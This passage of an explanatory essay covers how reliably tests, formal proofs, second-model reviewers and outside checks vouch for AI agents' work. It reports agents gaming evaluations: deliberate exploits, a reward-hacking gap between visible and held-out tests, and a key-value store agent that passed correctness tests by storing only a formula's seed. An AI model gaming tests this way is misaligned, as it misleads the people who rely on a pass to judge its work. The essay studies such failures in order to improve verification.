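Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table. Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. With Claude Code, the held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower than the visible score under all three search procedures.

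The largest gaps were in the largest programs. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, and the largest gap on tasks over 25,000 lines was 100 points. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though the relationship is loose ($R^2$ = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture. That name is arguably too strong, because a buggy program written in good faith also has a gap if combining features is harder than building them one by one. One of their experiments suggests that it often is. When they added combination tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the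 compiler task and hardly changed on several others. For a relying party, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, since passing the visible tests overstates the program's quality either way.

Held-out tests lose their value if the agent sees their results. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that each failure, error message and score reveals more about what the evaluator rewards. After enough rounds, an agent can fit its code to tests it has never read. They therefore recommend a final evaluation on inputs withheld throughout development.

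### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is, which a relying party may want to know before trusting a pass. It plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. The suite catches a fault if at least one test fails; otherwise it has passed a program known to be wrong. The table shows four planted faults in the refund function, first with the two tests above and then with a third test, which expects a refund of 50 for a 50-dollar return.

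| Planted fault | Effect | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price - 5` becomes `price + 5` | A 20-dollar return refunds 25 | Caught | Caught |
| The first `return price` becomes `return 0` | An 80-dollar return refunds 0 | Caught | Caught |
| `>=` becomes `>` | A 50-dollar return refunds 45 | Missed | Caught |
| `50` becomes `60` | A 55-dollar return refunds 50 | Missed | Caught |

The original two tests run every line but miss half of the planted faults, so the number of lines that tests run is a poor guide to how much they check. The share of missed faults estimates the suite's false acceptance rate, but only for faults of the planted kind. A suite that catches every changed symbol may still miss a much larger flaw, such as parts of a database program that don't fit together.

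Mutation testing also takes the present code as its standard, so it can't show whether a test's expected results are right, though it is good at exposing tests that check almost nothing. Planting further faults will not expose the function's mistaken refund of −2 for a 3-dollar return. If the agent had written a test that expects −2, that test would pass on the present code and catch the first fault in the table, just as the 20-dollar test does.

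### Requirements and the real world

The refund of −2 dollars is not a coding mistake in the usual sense. The shop's rule, read literally, leads to it, because nobody wrote down that a refund can't be negative. Krentsel and colleagues call this kind of problem a requirement gap. In their account, developers write down requirements $R$ and a model $M$ of the conditions in which the program will run (this "model" is a set of assumptions, not a language model). An evaluator $E$, which may be a test suite or a proof checker, then accepts or rejects the program $P$:

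$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

A pass can fall short of what people intend in the real world in three places:

| Gap | What goes wrong | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | $E$ accepts a program that violates $R$ under the conditions in $M$ | The code mishandles 50-dollar returns, and no test tries one |
| Requirement gap | $R$ differs from what people intend | The rule says nothing about returns under 5 dollars |
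| Model gap | $M$ differs from the real world | The tests use a stand-in payment service that never refuses a refund, but the real one sometimes does |

Their main example has two of these gaps. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps values under names and returns them on request. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable formula, so the agent's program stored only the formula's starting number and recomputed each value when asked. It passed every correctness test, and its reported speed was about six times the original. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in (Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to). The model gap was that real users' values don't follow a formula. Unpredictable test values would have narrowed the model gap but left the requirement unwritten.

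More tests written from the same requirements can narrow only the evaluation gap. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a remedy for each gap: tests hidden from the building agent for the evaluation gap, human approval of the requirements for the requirement gap, and evidence from the running system for the model gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. People discover some of what they want only when they see a program get it wrong, and reasoning inside a model cannot show that the model includes everything important.

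Tests can fully establish a narrow claim when every possible input can be tried. For example, an 8-bit adder circuit has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can check that it gives the right sum for every pair. That result doesn't cover the circuit's speed or power use, which are separate claims.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, studied how often software projects would accept code that passes its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem asks for a code change that resolves a reported issue, and the automated grader uses tests from the original human fix. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes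 without being told whether a human or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR treated this as the best rate one could expect and divided each model's approval rate by it. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These differences imply an automated score in the high fifties, a raw approval rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, even after the adjustment.

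The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error margins do not include. If some maintainers recognized the old human changes, the baseline is too high and the adjusted difference is too large. METR counted changes that failed the grader as rejected. It checked the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where valid work had failed the grader.

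The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported issue or broke other code, problems the tests should ideally have caught. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the issue text generally doesn't spell out. The second kind of rejection may not matter to someone who needs a working script for one afternoon.

The study covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The newest of these date from 2025, so the study's rates may not hold for current agents. Each model also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems.

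### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description of at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave its function another name failed at once.
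- In 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct answers makes models fail, so flawed tests are probably much more common in this group than in the benchmark as a whole. The finding amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500, and the true share is higher if the other 362 also contain flaws. The Decoder, a news site, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that figure applies only to the 138 problems.

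METR found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues, which doesn't necessarily contradict the audit. METR did not pick issues that models repeatedly fail, and even if a test could reject a correct solution, the particular solution it rejected may have been incorrect.

Passing an overly strict test can suggest that a model remembered the solution instead of working it out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. A remembered fix can still be correct, but it undermines the claim that the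 agent would do as well on a new problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). The detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate misses any flaws the filter overlooked.

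Most of the flaws the first audit found lower a benchmark's scores and do little direct harm to a relying party. Tests that let incomplete work pass are a greater concern. In SWE-bench Pro, the investigator agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the human engineers in 9.4%. An audit cited by Krentsel and colleagues found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified failed the developers' own tests.

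### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof can cover every possible input at once. In Lean, the proof checker used for many recent AI results, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's own precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions that the proof relies on. This holds even if an unreliable agent wrote the proof.

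In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap if the checker has no bugs, but it doesn't close the other two gaps. Suppose the shop asks an agent to prove that its refunds are never negative. The agent represents prices as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean accepts the proof immediately. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the statement is trivially true. The shop's program uses ordinary integers and still returns −2, so the agent's proof is correct but applies to a different function.

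Krentsel and colleagues give a more realistic example. A proof that a storage system survives crashes may assume that the disk really saves data when instructed to. If the disk doesn't, the system can lose data despite the proof.

A reader of a Lean proof has to check by hand whether the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, expresses what people meant, and which axioms the proof depends on. Lean can print the list of axioms. An extra axiom may assume the thing to be proved, and if an author has marked an unfinished step with a placeholder, that appears in the list too. These checks are usually much less work than reading the whole proof, but they take someone who understands both the subject and Lean.

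### The 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model had formalized the argument for every one in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. Only 42% of these results came with a complete Lean certificate, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

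On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that is not an error rate, because outside mathematicians had had almost no time to read the rest.

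Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, even for the results with certificates, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A missing condition or a slightly different definition could turn a famous open problem into an easier one, and Lean would still accept the proof.

An earlier OpenAI result had a related mismatch. In September, the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but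 the Lean proof does not check the paper's argument, which somebody still has to verify by reading it or formalizing it separately.

Outside mathematicians have so far given few definite verdicts on the October manuscripts. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the manuscripts include solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. The major claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, were unconfirmed at release. Reading the manuscripts is slow, partly because mathematicians find many of the AI-written papers almost impenetrable, according to the Hindustan Times.

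OpenAI has since arranged outside review even for a result that Lean has accepted. In October its models produced a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems, and formalized it in Lean the next day. Computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will lead the review, according to *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

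## When does review by a second model help?

Tests and proofs cover only what somebody has written down precisely. Someone has to read everything else, and a second language model can do that in minutes. Cross-model review means checking one model's output with a different model, in the hope that a model with different training will notice mistakes that the producer, the model that made the output, tends to miss. For example, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions an OpenAI plugin that lets users of Anthropic's Claude Code have Codex review their code.

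### Four kinds of independence

A label such as "reviewed by another model" covers only one of the four ways in which, according to Song, a reviewer can be independent of the producer:

- Conversation. The reviewer does not see the conversation in which the producer made the output. A model that reviews its own work in the same session still has its earlier reasoning in front of it.
- Review round. The reviewer makes a single pass and has no memory of an earlier review of the same output.
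- Role. The reviewer does not work under the producer, as a subagent does.
- Model. The reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

A reviewer can be a different model, start in a new conversation, or both. When an agent starts a copy of itself to review a fix to refund code, the copy has a new conversation, but it is the same model and takes its instructions from the agent it is checking. If a developer instead pastes the agent's whole session into another company's model, the reviewer is a different model, but it reads the agent's argument for the fix before it looks at the code.

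The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on what it receives. A reviewer that sees only the refund code can catch a negative refund, but it needs the shop's rule on fees to check whether the code follows that rule.

### An experiment with planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on each piece, for 900 sessions. Claude did four kinds, and three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did the other six; each outside model reviewed both with and without the original request.

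The table gives six of the ten results, as percentages. Song measured precision and recall against the planted errors. The scores are averages over sessions, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
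| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, as a subagent | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of all ten, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session was not statistically significant. With only 30 pieces, the comparison could have missed a real difference. The second pass was the only kind of review that differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse, so asking the same model to "check again" in the same conversation looks like a poor substitute for a new review. An outside reviewer isn't automatically better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored below Claude reviewing its own work. Even GPT-5.4 found fewer than four in ten planted errors, so a review that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

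Pairs of reviews did better. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh Claude reviews (adjusted p = 0.006). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors to the mixed pair's 82 on the 29 pieces where every call succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

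The best reviewer may depend on the material. On code, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7 against 37.2). On tutorials, all six kinds of outside review scored above all four kinds of Claude review. Song did not test these differences for significance. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of those cases, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

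### The experiment's own records

Song audited all 900 session records before the analysis and found problems that weaken the comparison with Claude. The outside models' records include each session's model name, duration and time. The 360 Claude records contain no raw model output, because the session that ran the reviews transcribed them into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run.

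Excluding that run raised the unadjusted p-value from 0.021 to 0.26 for Claude's advantage in a fresh session over the same conversation. The remaining Claude records are not known to be wrong, but nobody can check them against what the model wrote.

The scoring is uncertain too. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and shared keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Naming the right line was enough for a match, even if the reviewer described a different problem there. Finding a genuine error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. The keywords were mostly Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

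The 56.7% is also the highest result for mixed pairs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% depending on which runs were combined. Claude pairs ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, with older models and a different task, the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is a single-author preprint, and its main result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a review policy on it.

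### Correlated errors

A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. In Song's best-known pairing, errors that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%).

Correlated errors are mistakes that two models share more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured them on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for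 random choice.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A top model from a rival developer may therefore be a less independent reviewer than it appears.

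The cost of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts a wrong output with probability $f$, and a user accepts an output only if both reviewers do. Let $r$ be the correlation between their verdicts on wrong outputs, which is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Then

$$P(\text{both accept a wrong output}) = f^2 + r\,f(1-f)$$

The first term is the probability for independent reviewers, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With $f = 0.4$, the probability is 0.16 at $r = 0$ and $0.16 + 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.304$ at $r = 0.6$.

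The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Each reviewer accepts 95% of correct outputs, and for simplicity their verdicts on correct outputs have the same correlation.

| Correlation $r$ | Both accept a wrong output | Wrong outputs accepted, of 300 | P(correct given both accept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 48 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.232 | 70 | 0.90 |
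| 0.6 | 0.304 | 91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 120 | 0.85 |

The bottom row shows the result with a single reviewer. At $r = 0.6$, the second reviewer accepts 76% of the wrong outputs that the first reviewer accepted ($0.304 / 0.4$), although it accepts only 40% of all wrong outputs. Someone who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would expect 48 wrong outputs to pass both reviews, but 91 would pass.

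The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is how often two answers match when both are wrong. It is not a value for $r$, which depends on how often both reviewers are wrong about the same output. The counts from Song's main pairing give an $r$ of about 0.3 if we treat each missed error as a wrong output accepted and allow for the two models' different miss rates.

### A model's own errors

The correlation should be highest when the reviewer and the producer are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then adjusted for differences in how often each model accepts answers and how convincing its errors are.

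All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher, depending on the model. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

The author's name was hidden, so simple favouritism can't explain the result, though a model might still recognize its own style. Another experiment suggests a simpler cause, which is that the model misreads the image in the same way even in a fresh session. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

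Giving the reviewer something specific to observe helped more. Jin and colleagues had the model reduce the question to one visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of correct ones. The gain is modest and the lost correct acceptances are a real drawback, but the idea should carry over to code. A reviewer asked "what does this function return for a 3-dollar item?" can run the function and get −2, instead of possibly repeating the producer's reasoning, as it might if asked "is this function right?" The study tested small models on medical images, so the size of the effect in agents' work is unknown.

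### Stronger producers make less visible errors

A reviewer's false acceptance rate also depends on whose work it is reading. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems with known answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.2.

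The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of this drop, but nearly all the reviewers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the reviewer gets a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

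When the producer was strong, using GPT-4o as the reviewer improved the results little more than using a model with 7 billion parameters. Reviewers also rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, often because they had worked out a wrong answer themselves. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current reviewers that can run code may do better. But the false acceptance rate measured on an old producer's work can be far lower than the rate on its successor's work.

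### Judges of agents' work

The results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seem more encouraging. In each of 2,458 cases, a judge had to decide whether an agent's research report or the transcript of its coding run met one written requirement. People supplied the correct answers. The best judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met and unmet requirements) of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding.

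Three top judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made errors that overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that these judges are not interchangeable, even when their overall scores are close.

This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because the two figures measure different things. Kim and colleagues take the questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong answers always match, so that figure would be 100%. Peng and colleagues measure how much the sets of errors overlap.

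If two judges each get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 22 of those cases are the same, they get 138 different cases wrong between them. The overlap is 22/138, or 16%. Independent judges would share only about 6 errors, for an overlap of 4%. When one of these judges is wrong, the other is also wrong 28% of the time, compared with 8% across all cases. This corresponds to $r$ of about 0.2. If Peng and colleagues computed overlap this way, their judges' errors are less correlated than in the $r = 0.6$ example but still clearly correlated.

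The average overlap also combines two kinds of mistake: rejecting good work and accepting bad work. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and treated optional steps as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge and a lenient one will share few errors, but two lenient judges may accept much of the same bad work. Those shared false acceptances matter most to anyone relying on the result, and a single overlap figure for all errors doesn't show them separately.

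Newer evidence is less encouraging, because it suggests that models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It examined 84 of the most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on criteria with rating scales. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

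Some of these "errors" may be disputable, since many of them concern cases on which the human raters disagreed among themselves. The judges may also have shared an interpretation of the criteria that differed from the raters'. Either way, no panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member, and sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model from the vendors' cheaper tiers gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

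Running the same judge repeatedly also has limits. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over several runs of the same judge helped, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

### Disagreement as a warning

Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share errors, but users can still use disagreement to choose which outputs to check. In the example with 1,000 outputs, about 68% of the outputs that one reviewer accepts and the other rejects are wrong, compared with 30% of all outputs. The 68% figure is the same at every value of $r$ below 1, but higher correlation leads to fewer disagreements. Independent reviewers would disagree on 144 of the 300 wrong outputs, while reviewers with $r = 0.6$ would disagree on only 58.

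A second model doesn't even have to give a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed it the question and the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds the answer. Their measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and $p_i$ is the probability the second model assigns to token $i$, given everything before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token gets 0.01. A perplexity of 100 suggests something may be wrong.

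On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first model's uncertainty about its own answer scored only 0.59, because a model can be confidently wrong. But the signal fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored about 0.85.

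In Gorbett and Jana's tests, how the second model was used made a large difference. On school mathematics problems, having it solve the problem itself and comparing the answers gave an average AUROC of 0.90, against 0.62 for perplexity. Asking it whether the answer was right gave 0.60 on those problems and barely beat guessing on the other benchmarks. Solving the problem again takes more computation, and it catches an error only if the second model doesn't make the same one. The tests used small models and short answers, so they are weak evidence about long agent runs.

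When the two reviewers disagree, the result corresponds to Krausz's "indeterminate" outcome, with divergence as the reason. A third model can break the tie, but the majority may be wrong if two of the three share a blind spot. It's usually better to find out what the reviewers disagree about and test that point directly, for example by running the disputed refund.

### What a "checked by another model" label must state

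The bare label leaves out most of what determines its value. To be informative, it should fill the seven fields of any verification status and also state:

- Both models and their versions. The reviewer's name alone doesn't show whether it was checking its own errors, or those of a producer too strong for it.
- Whether the reviewer saw the original request and any of the producer's conversation or work report.
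- Whether this was the reviewer's first pass, and who wrote its instructions.
- Whether it only read the output, solved the task again or ran the code. The number of claims it judged at once matters too, since every model that Peng and colleagues tested on coding became less accurate when it judged four or five requirements in one call.
- What happened to each finding, and any disagreement with other reviewers.
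- Its false acceptance rate on similar work by the same producer, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it. If the label cites two reviewers, it should also give the rate at which both accept the same wrong output.

For an agent's refund fix, such a label would give both models' versions and might read: "On 7 October 2026, a model from another developer checked once whether commit 4e1c9a7 follows the refund rule. It worked in a new session, on instructions from the shop's engineer, and received the code and the rule but not the agent's work report. It read the refund function and ran six returns through it. The function refunded too much on one of them, an order with a discount code. The fault is still open. Nobody has measured how often this reviewer accepts wrong refund code from this agent."

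## What does checking by outside people and organisations add?

The shop's engineer in that last example wrote the reviewing model's instructions and decided what it would see. An outside check can take such choices away from the people who want the result to be right, but readers can't tell from the word "independent" which choices were taken away. It matters that the checker has no stake in the result, has enough access to test it, and uses a method that the producer did not choose.

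Suppose the company that sells the refund agent hires a consultant to confirm the fix. The consultant has a stake in the verdict if their next contract depends on it. An unpaid reviewer has no such stake, but lacks the necessary access if the company shows only the code and not the orders with discount codes. A third reviewer might have full access and nothing to gain, but the review will add very little if the company asks only for a rerun of the 212 tests the agent has already passed.

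Producers can also report outside checks of their own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets, and Anthropic reported success against 14 of 15 targets. The laboratories' involvement makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own measurements, but Anthropic still decided what to publish.

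### One checker, two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares the model's moves with those of human players. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran the games in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember.

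In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and a feature called compaction condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
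| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for both of the adapter's features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It objected that the official harness threw away a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. So ARC Prize chose the method behind the 62.7%, while the 99.9% depends partly on features that OpenAI designed and recommended. ARC Prize also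 had less access when checking the 99.9% result, because it can read a model's notes but not the reasoning that OpenAI's system retains.

The higher score, 99.9%, is arguably the better guide for a customer who will use Astra in OpenAI's own products, because those products use the same features. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model. ARC Prize labels both scores and plans to keep reporting them.

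A widely repeated comparison left out the harness labels and set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this. In the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

Readers of the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, could easily mistake an outside check for the company's own. The English version quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but the Japanese version changes this to the best model that OpenAI has ever tested. It also credits OpenAI with setting the human baseline, which came from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public.

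### Judges who had worked on the same question

Unlike a game, a research paper has no score, so somebody has to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and separate credit for computing.

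The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They praised the literature reviews and the engineering, but found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal inside a model could help after trying a few that didn't work.

These judges had excellent access because they had spent months on the same question and could tell whether the agent had made progress. They used a conference review, a method Anthropic had no part in choosing. The weak point is their stake in the result. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent.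 They published the reviews so that others can disagree, but withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper is not yet public.

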